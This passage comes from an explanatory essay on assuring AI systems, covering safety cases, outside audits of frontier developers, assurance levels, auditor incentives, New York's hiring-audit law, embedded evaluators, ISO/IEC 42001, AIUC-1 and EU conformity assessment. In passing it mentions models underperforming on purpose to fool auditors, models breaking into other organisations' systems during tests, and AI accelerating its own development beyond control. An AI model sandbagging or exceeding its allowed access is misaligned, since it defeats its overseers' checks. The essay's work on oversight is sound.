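METR has been more critical of the argument about automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, according to the formula for clean tests.

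For the August report, METR received much more private information on this subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

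### The danger of looking for favourable evidence

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence.

The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades, and a careful safety case would have exposed it in time. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the company's reports.

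Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases make this kind of failure more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects even honest engineers. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and noted that little research had tested whether safety cases make systems safer.

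The objection is serious for AI. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to want its safety case to succeed, and it can usually find some reassuring results among the hundreds of tests it has run. The hospital's managers would have a similar motive after announcing the tool to the press.

But the Nimrod disaster is weaker evidence against safety cases than it appears. People who left 40% of hazards open and didn't read reports would probably have filled in a checklist just as badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He recommended shorter documents that people could understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind writers to look for risks. Listing the doubts in the case itself also answers part of Leveson's objection. In the hospital example, a search for doubts revealed the nurses' trouble with urgent symptoms and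 changed how the service worked.

Another remedy is to appoint someone to argue that the system is unsafe. This person needs the same evidence as the people who wrote the safety case, enough time to run new tests, and a manager who does not want the product released. The role can become a formality too. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more widely when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. In response to a devil's advocate, people mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

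The hospital should therefore choose someone who really doubts the tool, such as a nurse who opposed it from the start, and give her a month away from her normal duties to look for problems. She might plant errors at the end of night shifts, or ask the developer for every test it left out. The board should publish her objections beside the safety case, with an answer to each. If she finds no new problems, that would be better evidence of safety than another page written by the tool's supporters.

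## Having outsiders audit the system and its developer

The nurse who looks for problems works for the hospital, so she can examine how her colleagues use the tool but not how the supplier built it. The hospital needs an auditor from outside both organisations to examine the supplier's work. Published documents can't replace this audit, because they leave out confidential details, which most readers could not interpret anyway.

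*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such audits could work for the companies that make the most capable models. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. This conflict of interest is a reason to read their case for auditing with some care, though it hardly affects their account of how audits go wrong.

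### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning the risks, systems and practices to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A single audit can cover less, but the report should list what the auditor left out and why. Buyers should be suspicious of a scope that narrowly excludes an awkward event. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach, for example, left out the warning from May.

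The next step is to choose the criteria, which can be laws, technical standards, good practice elsewhere in the industry or the company's own promises. The company's promises are the easiest choice but often the weakest, because a company that promised little will pass. There are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet, so auditors have to write some themselves. If they cannot name a finding that would have counted as a failure, a pass is no stronger evidence than passing the easy test in the Bayesian example.

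Access ranges from black-box, where the auditor can only send the system inputs and read its answers, through grey-box to white-box, where the auditor can examine everything, including the model's weights and training data. To prevent leaks, auditors may have to work on the company's premises or devices. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. If the company refuses a request without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. If an audit report lists no refusals and often relies on what "the company told us", the auditor probably had poor access.

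The audit team has to be competent and independent. Chiodo thinks it should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise some of the work goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists, but would make the lead responsible for the whole audit and forbid them to own shares in the company. An audit of the drafting tool by excellent engineers but no pharmacist would be weak. So would an audit by an unnamed firm, because the hospital could not look into the firm's ties to the supplier.

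Auditors should choose their own tests and write down in advance what would count as a failure. If the company supplied the questions, or watched the auditors ask them, it could train the next version to answer them. Auditors should also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that they are testing the system that customers use.

Before the auditors finalize their conclusions, the company gets a right of reply, so that it can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. An arbitrator can settle any disputes that remain. The auditors should record each objection and their answer, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the auditors corrected an error or gave in to the company. METR at least disclosed in its October review that it had made small changes after Anthropic's comments.

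The audit report should give the scope, the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommended fixes. The company's board needs the full report, while the public may get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. A badge on the supplier's website is almost worthless without a report to support it.

Each audit finding needs a deadline and a named person responsible for the repair, and the auditor should follow up by testing that repair. If the same finding appears in the next year's report, the company has ignored the audit.

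### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

An auditor can be right about everything in the scope and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone treats one part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the best-behaved system. An audit of only Anthropic's public models last summer would have missed Model 2, which the company's own staff used heavily.
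- Configuration drift: the system changes after the audit. The auditor tests the drafting tool while a filter blocks advice on children's doses, and in March the supplier relaxes the filter because another customer complained.
- Safe parts, unsafe assembly: the model drafts correctly from the records it receives, and another program correctly shortens long records. Together they produce a draft that ignores an allergy, because the program left out the page that mentioned it.
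- Boundary mismatch: the company protects one entrance and neglects another. Nurses log in to the tool securely, but the supplier copies patients' messages to a poorly protected server for its engineers.

A thief who copies the weights of a frontier company's model can run it without its filters, which can undo all the company's other safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

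Audit results expire because of configuration drift. If the supplier changes a relevant setting in one week out of ten, at random, the chance that the auditor's description still fits the system is about 25% after three months and below 1% after a year. The auditor should therefore state which model, safeguards and settings the conclusions depend on, and withdraw the conclusions when any of these changes materially. The hospital should need a new audit after a change of model, but not after a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions. Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

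Some things also need checking more often than others. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough audit once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident needs its own review. A system's settings can change overnight, so only automated monitoring can keep up with them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. A higher level doesn't mean the company did better, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible. In January 2026, they estimated when each level would be feasible. The last column updates those estimates to December.

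| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Feasible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests; a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards, but no deliberate concealment | Yes, since 2025 |
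| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems; training and testing logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for models that underperform on purpose; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore, but only in the areas sampled | Only just. The authors expected it by mid-2026 |
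| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, decision or member of staff | Constant monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them; accounting for computing power | Most concealment, including large secret training runs, but not sabotage of the monitoring itself | No. The authors' "possibly early 2027" now looks too soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware and unannounced visits | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; rewards for whistleblowers | Determined deception by a rich company, except by wholly new methods | No, and late 2027 looks unlikely |

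The update on AAL-2 rests mainly on the access, like an employee's, that Anthropic began giving a METR team in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That should be enough for an AAL-2 audit if METR uses it to repeat tests and question staff for some months. AAL-3 is further away than hoped, because it requires an engagement of several years with the authority to examine anything, and even this closer arrangement is only weeks old.

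The levels differ mostly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says about its own practices. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes the samples are typical and nobody is staging them. The remaining assumptions at AAL-3 are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat.

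The authors guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first audits they would count as AAL-1, so few have met even the recommended minimum.

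### Who picks and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the effects of changing this arrangement.

Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who cheated. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

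The researchers studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They placed about half in a new system, chosen at random, and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This covered the cost of measuring, and a factory could not withhold it.
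3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often just below it, where they would attract less attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

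Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The incentives therefore caused the improvement, and the state did not have to find more honest auditors. The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, a factory could bribe an auditor whom someone else had chosen.

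#### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from pollution in important ways. Two chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but two teams testing whether a model would deceive its developer may use different tests and disagree in good faith. Paying auditors for agreement could therefore reward them for copying one another. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, while few organisations can assess a frontier model, so there would be few auditors to assign at random. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Factories would have had much less reason to clean up if truthful reports had carried no consequences.

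The central fund carries over more easily. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 in research on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they audit. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping". This would reduce Anthropic's power over its own auditors, and proposing it is to the company's credit, but Anthropic will still choose its own auditors until a government or an industry body runs such a scheme.

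AI audits could also use repeat checks, in which a second team reruns a fifth of the first team's tests with the same access. This would expose invented or careless results even if the teams disagreed about what the results meant. These methods suit ordinary AI products better than frontier models. Pharmacists nearly always agree on whether a dose is wrong, so an audit of the hospital's drafting tool could use nearly all of the Gujarat system.

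### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of compulsory AI audits, although it has no comparison group. Since July 2023, it has applied to employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software.

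For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and examined 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

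Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.75, and an investigator may ask why. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 could be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Employers with the worst results therefore had the most reason not to publish them, so the high ratios in the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

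*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law up to June of that year. The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned its hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has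 agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

These figures show that an obligation to hire an auditor achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and the responsible authority barely checks. They don't show whether the law has reduced discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also cites the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But a broader law with the same hotline would also have gone largely unenforced.

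### Auditors with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff. At Anthropic, evaluators would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and they could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to government examiners, who sometimes work inside the banks they supervise.

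There is a strong case for letting outside evaluators work inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model, shortly before its release, could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The breach arose much earlier, during development. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

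Chiodo objected that evaluators who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also distrusted the company's proposed right to remove information. Edwards told Krywko that decisions about what to remove would be political and commercial rather than technical, and Chiodo thought a company that asks for this right in its first proposal has already failed on safety.

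The banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill described another weakness in the comparison with banks to CNBC. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if the company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC report. She added that bank examiners had failed to prevent major collapses and that critics had accused them of being too close to the banks. Giving AI evaluators similar legal powers therefore wouldn't be enough to answer Edwards.

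#### The replies

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others backed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, under conditions set out in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Each company should admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources, and that their work may achieve little if their findings have no influence on the company's decisions.

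The arrangements Anthropic announced in October meet some of these conditions. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is a more doubtful choice, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Readers of its findings will need to know how it keeps that business separate from its evaluations.

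Chiodo's advice to seek out people conflicts with his warning about making friends with them. A company could reduce the conflict by having one team gather evidence inside the building and another, which never meets the staff, write the conclusions. The objection about removed information is harder to answer. METR's readers benefited from knowing that Anthropic had withheld evidence about automated research, but they still could not judge that evidence. Companies should at least let someone with no stake in the dispute decide whether a passage is too dangerous to publish.

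Evaluators without a veto can still be useful. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for several developers, said in the same CNBC report that his team can force a company to make an informed decision before release. Managers who release a model despite a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the problem, but only if someone outside the company eventually reads the warning.

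### Who checks the auditors

Embedding is voluntary, and so is the promise in the White House accord to hire an auditor by 31 December. But Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives the state time to avoid New York City's mistakes, though frontier developers will probably release several generations of models before then.

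Financial audits were compulsory long before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but they did not prevent its fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and punishes bad audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would write standards that the government approves, license auditors and sometimes have a second team redo an audit to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

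An oversight board could be captured by the industry whose auditors it oversees, or by one government. Under the proposal, many of its members would come from outside both AI and auditing, its money would come from several sources, and several governments would appoint members. It would also pay well enough to compete for staff. With inexperienced inspectors, the board would miss problems, as did the New York department that found only one in 32 audits.

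Legislation may take years. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Until that happens, buyers and insurers can help by publishing which auditors' reports they accept and why. An independent group could also compare different auditors' reports on the same company. Large disagreements between auditors who had the same evidence would suggest that at least one did poor work.

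### The risk of ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become "rituals of verification". Auditors can rarely check a complicated activity directly, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into producing records that auditors can inspect, and people feel reassured even though the activity may be no better. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits rather than asking whether audits work.

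Much of the evidence supports Power's argument. Gujarat's auditors filed a standard report every year without always taking the measurements, and New York's employers could post a report that had no pass mark. Auditing whole companies, as proposed, can avoid abstraction errors, but it also carries the risk that Power described. An auditor with a few weeks to assess a company's "safety culture" will be tempted to count policies and training sessions, and may end up examining only the company's paperwork.

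But the Gujarat experiment is also the best answer to Power. The same kind of audit, on the same form, led factories to pollute less once the auditors had a reason to measure honestly and someone repeated their readings. The audits there had become a ritual because of bad incentives, and those could be changed. The experiment cannot show whether this also works where the auditor has nothing as definite as a pollution reading to report.

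An AI auditor can keep an audit from becoming a ritual by tracing some records back to the events they describe. If the supplier's log records that reviewers approved a release on 3 May, the auditor should ask them separately what they examined and rerun one of the tests they saw. Two warning signs for buyers are a fee too low to pay for the work and an auditor who has never reported a serious failure despite auditing many companies that must have had some.

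### A level for the hospital's supplier

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for frontier developers, but the hospital can use them too. It should ask for AAL-2, covering only the drafting service and the supplier's practices that affect it.

AAL-1 would cost less, but it would repeat much of what the hospital can do itself by sending the tool difficult messages. The hospital's safety case also requires that the version its pharmacists tested is the version its nurses use, that the supplier reported its bad results as well as its good ones, and that a nurse's report of a dangerous draft will reach someone who can act on it. The hospital cannot check these facts from outside. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly rely on what the supplier said about them, while an AAL-2 auditor would compare the two versions, repeat some of the supplier's tests and trace how the company handled a few old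 complaints.

AAL-3 would give better protection against a supplier that set out to deceive its auditors, but nobody can provide it yet. The hospital also needs it less than a government worried about catastrophic misuse does, because nurses read each draft before it goes out, pharmacists recheck a sample of the replies, and the board can stop the drafts the same day.

The price of an audit is an obstacle. Suppose the tool saves 100 hours of staff time a day, worth $50 an hour, or about $1.8 million a year. A $1 million audit would take more than half of that, although auditing a small supplier should cost less than auditing a frontier company. If ten hospital groups using the same supplier split the bill, each would pay $100,000, or less than 6% of its saving.

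A shared fund would also let the hospitals copy Gujarat's approach. They could list the auditors with suitable skills and no ties to the supplier, choose one at random and pay it a fixed fee. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. Since an AAL-2 audit takes months, the hospitals should start in January 2027 to have a report before the safety case begins on 1 July. The report should expire when the supplier changes the model or its safeguards, and the contract should require the supplier to announce such changes in advance.

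If the supplier has adapted another company's frontier model, the hospital also needs to know who audited that model. A hospital group has little influence over a frontier developer, so it may have to settle for a published AAL-1 report on the model and rely more on its own tests. It has more influence over the supplier, which wants the contract. If the supplier refuses an AAL-2 audit that its customers would pay for, the board should ask why, and keep hospital staff writing the replies about drugs until it gets a good answer.

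## Certifying against a standard

A supplier that refuses an audit may instead offer the hospital a certificate, which is appealing because the supplier has already paid for it and it fits on one page. The hospital still has to find out which standard the assessor used, what the assessor examined and why it should trust the result.

### From the standard to the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. A certificate for it usually involves four kinds of organisation:

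1. Standards body: ISO and IEC write the standard, using a committee of experts from national standards bodies.
2. Certifier: an outside firm audits the supplier and issues the certificate. The supplier chooses and pays the firm.
3. Accreditation body: an organisation such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
4. Peer assessors: accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body.

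Accreditation matters because anyone can issue a certificate. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reports a warning from BSI, Britain's standards body, that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI. BSI sells accredited certification, so it would gain if buyers avoided unaccredited rivals, but buyers can check a certifier's accreditation for free with the accreditation body. Accreditation covers particular standards, so a firm accredited to certify information security may have no accreditation for AI.

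Certifiers also have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It adds rules for AI to the general ones for firms that certify management systems, and covers conflicts of interest, the knowledge auditors need, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. ANAB had already granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the certifier Sensiba. Certificates last three years, so some of those now in use date from before ISO/IEC 42006. The new rules should make incompetent audits rarer, but the supplier still chooses and pays its certifier.

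### Certifying management or certifying a product

A management certificate means that the supplier has an orderly way of finding and dealing with problems such as dosing mistakes. A product certificate would mean that a particular version of the drafting tool met a stated requirement, such as a limit on dosing mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are management certificates. A product certifier can reuse the results of a management audit, as ISO explains in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, but it still has to examine the product.

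The audit for ISO/IEC 42001 has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In stage 1 the auditor reviews the supplier's documents and the design of its management system. In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the system works in practice. The certifier then returns every year for a shorter audit. At the hospital's supplier, the auditor might look for:

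- a policy on AI, with named people responsible for carrying it out
- a method for assessing risks, and records showing that staff used it
- an assessment of how the tool could affect patients and other people
- evidence that staff are competent and that someone deals with reported errors
- internal audits, and meetings at which senior managers acted on the results

The standard lets each supplier decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one supplier's model writes 4.5 dangerous drafts per 1,000 and another's writes 45. Both suppliers could get a certificate if each had assessed its error rate, accepted it under its own criteria and kept proper records. A supplier can also leave out any of the 38 controls in the standard's annex if it gives a reason. It lists its choices in a statement of applicability, and a buyer can learn more from this statement than from the certificate.

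Good management is still worth checking. The warning at OpenAI that took more than a month to reach the right people was a management failure, and an auditor who traced a few old warnings might have found the weakness. But certification under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee that a company will have no serious incidents. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and its models began breaking into other organisations' systems during tests in April 2026. The certifier may still have done its job properly, but a customer who took the certificate as evidence that Anthropic would quickly notice such an incident would have been wrong.

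### A certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the scheme and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, a start-up, announced $15 million of investment in July 2025. If the hospital let its tool book appointments as well as draft replies, the supplier might seek AIUC-1 certification.

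AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the holder must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide. Frequent testing suits AI better than a yearly check because a supplier may change its model several times a year.

Certificates under the scheme cover particular products. In August, KPMG (2026) announced one for aIQ Capture after more than 900 technical tests. Even if all 900 had tested for the same failure and found none, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as one in 300. The tests covered several kinds of failure, so the evidence about each is weaker. They also don't give the hospital a failure rate for its own messages.

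In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser worries more about AIUC's overlapping roles. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside auditors collect the other evidence, but AIUC accredits them and the customer chooses among them. Zeltser compares this to companies paying credit rating agencies to rate their debt. The agencies' inflated ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

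AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. Fire insurers set a precedent for this idea when they helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894. But the incentive only works above a certain level of risk. Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful product whose faults add one percentage point to the chance of a $5 million claim. The expected cost is $50,000, so certifying the product would still be profitable. At three percentage points, the expected cost would be $150,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. But if the policy paid at most $1 million, certifying even that product would be profitable. The insurer also loses nothing from harm that never leads to a claim. For example, a patient who gets worse after an agent's bad reply may never connect the two.

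Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes AIUC's chief executive on the confidence that "leading insurers" have in the scheme. Only the company that would pay a claim has the incentive the founders describe, so a buyer should also ask which company that is.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering an assessment that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an older examination of how service companies protect data (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership may improve auditing, but most of the favourable accounts of AIUC-1 come from firms that sell the certification or hold it, and nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause less harm.

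AIUC's advice is nevertheless useful. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international body that monitors financial stability, lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, access to new tools, and a new group of customers. The hospital could copy the list into its contract without buying anything from AIUC.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

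The certificates described so far are voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, developers will have to establish that a "high-risk" system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A developer that passes signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on its system, as manufacturers do with toys.

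In most cases the developer assesses itself. A notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, takes part only in some:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or for deciding who gets benefits | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The developer, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
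| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The official standards in the table are harmonised standards. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a developer who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers, so engineers can check a system against the standard rather than against a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy".

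Most of these standards do not exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first appeared only in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so a developer of biometric systems cannot yet use them to avoid a notified body. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, and a certificate for it creates no legal presumption.

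The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission also blamed delays in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates, which come from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It would have been unreasonable to make companies prove compliance with tests that nobody had written. But people rejected by hiring software, who had no part in the delay, will wait 16 months longer for protection.

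Another gap may last longer, because the duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If the hospital group operates in the EU and buys its drafting tool in 2027, it could use the tool for some time without anyone having assessed it under the AI Act. EU law on medical devices might still protect patients. Software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. A tool that drafts advice about doses might qualify, but one limited to appointments would not.

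#### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In a 2024 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the EU's approach in the AI Act wrongly equates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. Acceptability is a judgement about a level of risk, usually made by an expert or the developer. Trust also depends on how people see the institutions involved, and it comes in degrees, while a system either passes or fails its conformity assessment. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they doubted that the Act would produce the public trust the EU hoped for.

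The distinction matters for the hospital, whose safety case allowed up to 0.74 harmful replies a day from drafts about drugs. A panel of experts might accept that rate because staff also make mistakes. A patient could agree with the panel and still have good reason to distrust a supplier that had hidden an earlier fault. Under the Act, the developer judges whether the risk left after its precautions is acceptable, so in a self-assessment the interested party decides both how large the risk is and whether it is too large.

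Conformity assessment is still useful despite this criticism. An assessor can measure an error rate far more easily than a company's honesty, and patients benefit from fewer errors whatever the EU calls the result. But the criticism is a reason to read the CE mark narrowly, as a claim that the system met certain requirements on a certain date.

If standards settle what is acceptable, people should be able to see who writes them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November 2026 that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed. In October the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing European standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation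 pressures* (2026). The faster schedule may make openness harder, because companies can spare staff for committee meetings at short notice more easily than patients' groups can, though the proposal also aims to help smaller firms take part.

### Evidence from older schemes

AI certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they improve AI systems. Some of the record of older certification schemes is discouraging.

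#### Trust seals on websites

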